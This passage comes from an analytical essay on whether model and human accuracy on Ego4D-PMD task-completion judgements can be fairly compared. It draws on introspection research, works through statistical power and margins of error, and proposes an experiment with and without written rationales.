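This effect has been replicated, but its size depends on timing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated a Registered Replication Report in which many laboratories followed the same plan, fixed in advance. When people described the robber straight after the video, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who hadn't described him. When they described him 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, the difference was 16 points.

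The comparison with the cloth is again imperfect. Faces are hard to describe, whereas "the edges lie together" describes most of what matters about a fold. The people in these experiments also had to rely on memory, while annotators can keep looking at the photograph. Verbal overshadowing is more of a concern for instructions that depend on subtle appearance, such as whether dough is smooth enough.

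Another study helps explain why giving reasons hurt performance in these experiments but helped in the work of McDonnell and colleagues. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000), giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task, judging the appeal of advertisements, but better at an analytical one, estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. Models show a similar pattern, since written reasoning helps them more with calculation than with perception.

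The way people are asked to report their thinking also affects how well they perform. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons covering almost 3,500 participants. People who thought aloud, saying whatever was on their minds, performed about as well as people who worked in silence. People who had to explain or describe what they were doing tended to perform better. Explaining therefore often requires thinking that the person wouldn't otherwise have done, and when it does, a written rationale can't be a plain record of an implicit one.

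### Do people know their own reasons?

The reasons people state for a verdict may not be the ones that produced it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it had played a part.

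Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements with general theories about what usually makes someone like or choose a thing. In support of this, they found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Critics accepted some of the examples but not the general conclusion. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the theory was almost impossible to disprove, since its supporters could dismiss any accurate report as a lucky guess. They also pointed out that researchers often asked participants about influences that could be detected only by comparing groups, though each participant had experienced just one condition. They thought researchers should ask when people have access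 to their reasons, not whether they do.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers probably examined the pairs of stockings from left to right, and that people who compare things in sequence often favour the later ones. The shoppers' choices would then have depended on how each pair compared with the one before, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. On this account, the shoppers were right to say that they hadn't chosen a pair for its position.

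A later experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

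This shows that people can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with their decision, but not that they always do. Choosing between two similar faces is a matter of taste, often with no clear reason to report. Someone who says a cloth isn't folded because it is lying flat has named a plain fact that would justify the verdict and could easily have caused it. An explanation given afterwards deserves less trust on the harder photographs, where the object is half hidden and the annotator relies on a general impression.

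### Looking for an implicit reason in a person

The earlier definition of an implicit reason, an inferred fact that affects the verdict but goes unstated, also applies to people. A fact can be an implicit reason even if the person never thinks it in words and can't report it.

Spröte, Schmidt and Fleming (2016, *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history*) asked people to mark the axis of symmetry on various shapes. When a shape looked as if something had taken a bite out of it, people placed their marks almost as though the bite weren't there. The same happened when they had to say which end was the front. The inference that part of the shape was missing changed their answers, even though nobody had asked them about bites.

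To find such reasons in task-completion judgements, a researcher could start by showing people and a model the same matched photographs, which differ only in the fold or only in the tablecloth. This test doesn't depend on anyone's explanation.

Other tests could separate silent reasoning from perception. One group of annotators could see each Ego4D-PMD photograph for 100 milliseconds and another for as long as they liked. If both groups were right about 71% of the time, a longer look would add little. Any difference would probably be largest on the "incomplete" frames, where the right objects are present and only their state is wrong. A third group could repeat a word aloud while judging, a common way of disrupting inner speech, and a fourth could tap a rhythm. If accuracy fell in the third group but not the fourth, the annotators would seem to be relying on words.

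Stated reasons need a different check. Kutlu and colleagues mention image studies in which annotators mark the region that supports their label. Annotators of Ego4D-PMD could do the same after each verdict. The researcher could then cover that region and show the photograph to new people. If covering it changed their verdicts more than covering an equally large region elsewhere, the marked region would contain evidence that people use. The test wouldn't prove that this evidence decided the original annotator's verdict, but it would rule out many invented reasons.

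Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests another control, in which people see the instruction and the verdict but not the photograph, then guess the reason. If their guesses were as specific and accurate as the annotators' reasons, those reasons would be poor evidence of what the annotators saw. A model's rationale is likewise poor evidence when the model can write an equally good one without the image.

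The most direct test of the footnote's claim would be to randomly assign people to give only a verdict, think aloud, or write a reason first, using the same photographs and the same pay. If people already form a full rationale implicitly, writing it down should take longer but leave their verdicts much the same. If their accuracy changed, that would mean writing the rationale was helping or harming their judgement, as it can for a model.

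## What a fair comparison between models and people requires

In their footnote on implicit rationales, Storks and colleagues caution against reading too much into the small gap between GPT-4o's verdict-only score (69.2%) and the human score (72.0%). Their caution is reasonable, but better reasons for it are that the human score comes from only 100 photographs and that the two tests differed in several ways unrelated to rationales.

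### The argument in the footnote

In their main comparison, Storks and colleagues set the human score against the best result from the rationale-producing test. This was LLaVA's 67.8%, with example questions and selection by score, and they conclude that models still lag slightly behind people. The footnote answers an obvious objection, that another model came closer to people by skipping the rationale. Spelled out, the argument is:

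1. GPT-4o's 69.2% with a verdict alone is closer to the human score than LLaVA's 67.8%.
2. People form a rationale implicitly when they decide.
3. The verdict-only test leaves out the step of forming a rationale.
4. If a test leaves out a step that people take, its scores aren't on an equal footing with theirs.
5. GPT-4o's closeness to people therefore needs qualifying.

Storks and colleagues don't state premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

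The ranking in premise 1 is correct, but it depends on a 1.4-point difference between GPT-4o and LLaVA, or 28 of 2,000 photographs. That difference would be statistically significant only if the two models gave different verdicts on fewer than about 10% of the photographs. Two models that are each wrong on about 30% of the photographs probably disagree more often than that.

The next two premises depend on what an implicit rationale is. If it is silent reasoning in sentences, the verdict-only test leaves it out, but nobody has shown that the annotators reasoned this way. If it is an unstated inference from the photograph, people very likely make one, but a model may too. The argument works only if there is one kind of rationale that people use and GPT-4o did not.

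Even if people do reason silently and this makes them more accurate, it isn't clear which way to adjust the comparison. GPT-4o would then have come within 2.8 points of them without a step that helped them, which would make its score more impressive. The small gap would count for less only if leaving out the rationale made GPT-4o's test easier than the one people took. GPT-4o did score higher without the self-dialog, but the annotators didn't have to write one either.

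Storks and colleagues may have been thinking more about explanation than accuracy. In an appendix, they warn that the two kinds of model score are "not directly comparable", because a model that gives only a verdict doesn't have to justify it. But the annotators didn't have to justify their verdicts either.

### The case for comparing verdicts with verdicts

The opposite reading is that the verdict-only test is the right one to compare with the human score. In that test, GPT-4o and the annotators each received a photograph and an instruction, chose between two answers, and did not have to write anything else. The comparison therefore requires no assumption about how people reach their answers.

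*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people's scores on visual questions depend on the test conditions, recommends giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. For a fair comparison with LLaVA's 67.8%, the annotators would have had to write yes-no questions without looking at the photograph, then answer each one without looking at the instruction.

However, a person and a model that give the same kind of answer may not have had the same opportunity to think. The annotators could look at the photograph again and change their minds before answering. Nobody has measured whether they used that time to reason in words, but if they did, the closest match would be a model that may generate hidden thinking but is scored only on its verdict. Of the two comparisons that Storks and colleagues report, the one with GPT-4o's verdict-only score still seems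 fairer, because the annotators also had to give only a verdict.

The footnote also combines two questions that Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) treat separately in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A system is "human-level" if it is as accurate as people, and "human-like" if its errors and uncertainty resemble theirs. A model could be right 72% of the time without forming anything like a human rationale. How it reached its answers would matter for whether it is human-like, but not for whether it is human-level.

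Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against dismissing a model's ability just because its method differs from a person's. In their example, a model that adds numbers with an algorithm people don't use can still add if the algorithm works on new numbers, but a model that has memorised a table of sums can't. The idealised judge that only looks for the object is more like the model that memorised the table, since it could do well on Ego4D-PMD while approving every unfolded cloth. A model's method therefore matters when it works only on a particular test, and a written rationale is one way to look for such a shortcut.

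*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between necessary and sufficient mechanisms. If people reach 72% by forming implicit rationales, then such rationales are sufficient for 72%, but a model may not need them.

### What the sample sizes allow

The human majority was right on 72 of 100 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 62.5% to 79.9%, while GPT-4o's, based on about 2,000 photographs, runs from roughly 67% to 71%. In percentage points, the gap between them is

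2.8 ± 1.96 × √(72.0 × 28.0 / 100 + 69.2 × 30.8 / 2,000) = 2.8 ± 9.0.

The results are therefore compatible with people scoring anywhere from 6 points below GPT-4o to almost 12 points above it. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the human results, so testing GPT-4o on all 52,000 items in the full test set would reduce the margin of error only from 9.0 points to 8.8.

LLaVA's gap of 4.2 points has the same margin of error, so the data don't establish that the best rationale-producing model lags behind people. They also don't establish that GPT-4o is closer to people's score than LLaVA is, because LLaVA would be closer if the true human score were below 68.5%. People clearly did better than GPT-4o did after a self-dialog, by 16.6 points with a margin of error of about 9.

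The annotators' average score of 71.3% is slightly more precise than the majority-vote score. It is based on 300 judgements, but these aren't independent, because people often made the same errors on the same photographs. Based on a rough estimate of how often this happened, the average has a margin of error of about 7 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 points, a study with separate photographs for people and the model would need

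(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.720 × 0.280 + 0.692 × 0.308) / 0.028² ≈ 4,150

independent photographs on each side. The test set is large enough, but three human judgements on each photograph would take about 500 people judging 25 photographs apiece. Using the same photographs for both sides would help. If people and GPT-4o gave different verdicts on 20% of them, about 2,000 would be enough. With the 100 photographs in the actual study, the chance of detecting a gap reaches 80% only when the gap is about 13 points.

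The comparisons between a model's two ways of judging are much more precise, because both used essentially the same 2,000 photographs. Only photographs on which the two verdicts differ affect the result. If they differ on *D* photographs, and one way of asking gets *L* more of them right than the other, the lead is beyond chance at the usual 5% level when

*L* / √*D* > 1.96.

Storks and colleagues don't report *D*, but this formula gives the largest value it can have before chance could explain the change:

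| Self-dialog compared with the same model's verdict alone | Change in accuracy | Photographs | Beyond chance if the verdicts differ on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | −13.8 points | 276 | Any share |
| LLaVA, plain | −5.4 points | 108 | Any share |
| Llama 3, plain | −3.6 points | 72 | 67% |
| InstructBLIP, plain | +1.3 points | 26 | 9% |
| InstructBLIP, with examples and selection | +4.4 points | 88 | Any share |
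| LLaVA, with examples and selection | +1.7 points | 34 | 15% |
| Llama 3, with examples and selection | −2.9 points | 58 | 44% |

GPT-4o's drop is far too large to be due to chance. Even if its two sets of verdicts differed on about 75% of the photographs, the most its scores allow, the drop would be about seven times its standard error. The losses of LLaVA and Llama 3 with the plain self-dialog are also statistically reliable, since even two unrelated sets of verdicts with Llama 3's accuracies would differ on only about 47% of the photographs.

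LLaVA's gain of 1.7 points is doubtful, because it would be statistically significant only if the improved self-dialog left at least 85% of LLaVA's verdicts unchanged. Storks and colleagues say that better rationales can recover the lost accuracy "and more". Their results support this for InstructBLIP, but show only that LLaVA recovered roughly the accuracy it had lost.

These calculations account only for chance in which photographs were chosen. Other sources of error include tuning the threshold on just 500 photographs and picking the best of several versions afterwards.

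### Other differences between the two tests

Even with thousands of photographs, the human and model scores would be hard to compare because so much else differed:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,000 | 100 |
| Threshold for calling a task complete | Tuned on 500 labelled photographs | Each person's own, without feedback |
| Verdict scored | A single verdict | The majority of three |
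| Guidance | A short prompt | Written guidelines with a worked example |
| Unclear photographs | No advice | Advice to make a best guess |

Storks and colleagues say they drew the 100 photographs at random from the testing data, but they don't say whether that means the balanced sample of 2,000 or the full test set. The difference matters because about 65% of the items in the full set are mistakes, so someone who always answered "No" would score about 65% on it, compared with 50% on the balanced sample. Reporting each model's accuracy on the same 100 photographs would remove this doubt, and if the photographs came from the 2,000, the models' verdicts on them already exist.

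Tuning probably favoured the models, since it corrected any general lean towards "Yes" or "No". People's answers could be corrected in the same way. Each annotator gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, which together form a ten-step scale from a certain "No" to a certain "Yes". A researcher could use some of the photographs to find the best cut-off on that scale and score people on the rest. Alternatively, the researcher could leave both uncorrected and score the model on the word it writes.

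The majority vote favoured people by only 0.7 points. It is fairer to compare a single model's verdict with a single person's, and a panel of three people with three models or three runs.

The annotators' written guidelines may matter more. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a finding by Lakretz and others that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The annotators of Ego4D-PMD received no feedback, but they did have guidelines, which would be easy to add to the models' prompt.

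Some differences between people and models will remain. Unlike algorithms, people get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. Fatigue was probably not a problem for these annotators, who judged 25 photographs each, but it would have been if each had judged all 2,000.

### When a test hides an ability

Psychologists distinguish what someone can do (competence) from what they do on a particular test (performance). Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applies this distinction to machines. In one of his examples, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer when an object in a puppet show floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew.

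Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each. For the cloth, a researcher could reduce the photograph's resolution to what people can make out, or limit how long people may look. Adapting the task would mean letting each person or model use the method that suits it best, so GPT-4o would answer directly and InstructBLIP would use the improved self-dialog. The researcher would have to choose each model's method using separate photographs, because choosing it on the test photographs would inflate the scores.

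Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test can hide a model's abilities. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer is $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while in the less demanding one, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two prices. They also tested grammar, either by asking a model which of two sentences was more correct, which was more demanding, or by comparing the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. Models generally did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

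The verdict-only test of Storks and colleagues demands little beyond the judgment itself, since it compares the probabilities of two answers. The self-dialog adds demands that have little to do with recognising a folded cloth, such as writing a suitable question without access to the photograph. A lower score after a self-dialog therefore doesn't show that the model is worse at judging photographs than its verdict-only score suggests.

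But the losses don't follow the pattern that Hu and Frank found, in which extra demands hurt smaller models most. GPT-4o lost the most, while the much smaller InstructBLIP lost nothing on the test images. This may be because the four models differ in much more than size, whereas Hu and Frank compared versions of the same model that were as alike as possible. GPT-4o's self-dialog also ran without the software rules that shaped the smaller models' questions. Still, extra demands that hurt weaker models more can't fully explain the losses.

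A model can also fail a verdict-only test despite having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a student who can't do a sum in their head but can with pen and paper. This matters most for instructions that combine several facts, such as the one about the tomato seedling. A reliable score on either kind of test shows that a model can do at least that well, though a model that scores poorly on one may still be able to do better.

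### Standards for human baselines

A human baseline also depends on how people took the test. Kang and colleagues collected more than 35,000 answers from 153 people to 960 visual questions from ten benchmarks. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they were right 66.9% of the time. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people in the first condition and six in the second, although the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

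Published human scores can be difficult to reproduce. The published human score on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. In the best of Kang and colleagues' conditions, people scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, although they had only two answers to choose from. The targets may have been too small to make out without zooming in. If the annotators of Ego4D-PMD couldn't zoom in either, some of their errors may have the same cause, since an object like the trowel in the bin is easy to miss in a small picture.

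A human score is not an upper limit either. Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the questions that the human majority got wrong in the best condition. A better judge, or one who named things as the narrators do, could well exceed 72%, although Storks and colleagues raise the possibility of treating human performance as an upper bound on Ego4D-PMD.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out the details a report should give about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human score isn't an average or the same measure as the model's score, the report should explain why.

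By these standards, Storks and colleagues did better than most. They give the number of annotators, their education and their connection to the study, print the instructions in full, and report both the average and the majority score. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. For Ego4D-PMD, Storks and colleagues don't report the size of the photographs, whether people could zoom in, how long they took to answer, or how many of the 100 photographs showed successes.

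### Photographs that people can judge

Another approach is to keep only items that people find easy. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, included a question only if three people independently answered it correctly. They also removed questions that models found easy or could answer from the text alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876 questions, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. On counting questions, the best score was 27.5%.

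Based on a rough estimate from the human study, only about 55 of the 100 Ego4D-PMD photographs would pass such a screen. If a model failed on one of those, a doubtful label or an inconclusive picture would be a much less likely explanation. The screen isn't perfect, because three people guessing would all be right one time in eight.

Screening for photographs on which people agree with the labels also fixes the human score at 100%, so a human baseline would require new people to judge them. The comparison would leave out any photographs on which a model does better than people. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that people guessed the goals of someone wearing smart glasses with 93% accuracy, compared with 84% for the best model. They tested people on 586 of 3,477 recordings, chosen for high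 agreement between annotators, which probably raised the human score.

Ying and colleagues would keep the ambiguous items. They had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgements, and the answers matched the official labels only 69.7% of the time on average. They object to majority votes because voting hides how people disagree, and they recommend asking people to rate each answer on a scale and to rate their confidence separately. They also distinguish items with unclear evidence from items where people understand the task differently. Ego4D-PMD probably has both kinds, since a hand may be covering the cloth, or two people may disagree about whether one fold is enough.

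Whether a cloth is folded is less subjective than whether a joke is funny, so it makes sense to keep a correct answer for each photograph. The best compromise is probably to keep the difficult photographs, have people who watched the whole clip check the labels, and report results separately for photographs people agree on and those they don't.

### An experiment with four conditions

A researcher could test whether the missing rationale makes the comparison unfair by adding a model to the experiment on people suggested earlier. The people and the model would judge the same photographs, with and without a required rationale. When a rationale is required, they would write a sentence or two about what in the photograph bears on the instruction, then give a verdict. Each person would take part in only one condition, because someone who had already explained a photograph might remember it. The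 same model can be used in both conditions, since it keeps no memory between runs.

People and the model would receive the same guidelines and the same image, with the option to zoom in, and would rate their confidence so that the researcher could set thresholds the same way for both. The main runs would need a model whose hidden thinking can be switched off completely. Extra runs with thinking on would show whether being able to reason privately has the same effect as a written rationale. The photographs should include many more "incomplete" frames than the current sample, so that a judge can't do well just by finding the cloth.

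The result that matters most is the difference between two changes:

(people with a rationale − people without) − (model with a rationale − model without).

If a rationale left people's accuracy unchanged but lowered the model's by as much as the self-dialog lowered GPT-4o's, about 360 photographs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one judgement per photograph in each human condition, this would take 29 people judging 25 photographs each, or somewhat more people to allow for differences between them. Detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 2,600 photographs.

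The possible results would have different implications:

| Effect of the rationale on people | Effect on the model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better | Writing gives the model a useful step that people may already take, as the footnote implies. |
| None | Worse | The required text hinders the model, so the verdict-only comparison is fairer. |
| Better | None or worse | People don't fully take this step unless they have to, so the footnote's assumption is wrong or incomplete. |
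| Better | Better | Both leave useful work undone when they give only a verdict, so the scores should come from the same condition. |
| Worse | Worse | Putting the evidence into words gets in the way, and the verdict alone is the better measure for both. |
| None | None | Either way of asking gives the same comparison. |

If writing a rationale has no effect on people's judgments, they may already have formed the same reasons silently, or they may decide first and write a justification afterward. Measuring accuracy can't show which explanation is right, but the tests of implicit reasons described earlier might.

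The experiment could also show whether a rationale makes the model's errors more like people's. Kang and colleagues count how often a model and the human majority give different answers, then divide by the number expected if the model's errors were random. At accuracies of 69.2% and 72.0%, random errors would produce different answers on about 42% of the photographs. If GPT-4o and the annotators differed on only 33%, the ratio would be 0.8, meaning that they fail on the same photographs more often than chance would predict. If a rationale lowered this ratio without changing GPT-4o's accuracy, the model's errors would be more human-like, but its accuracy would be no closer to human level.
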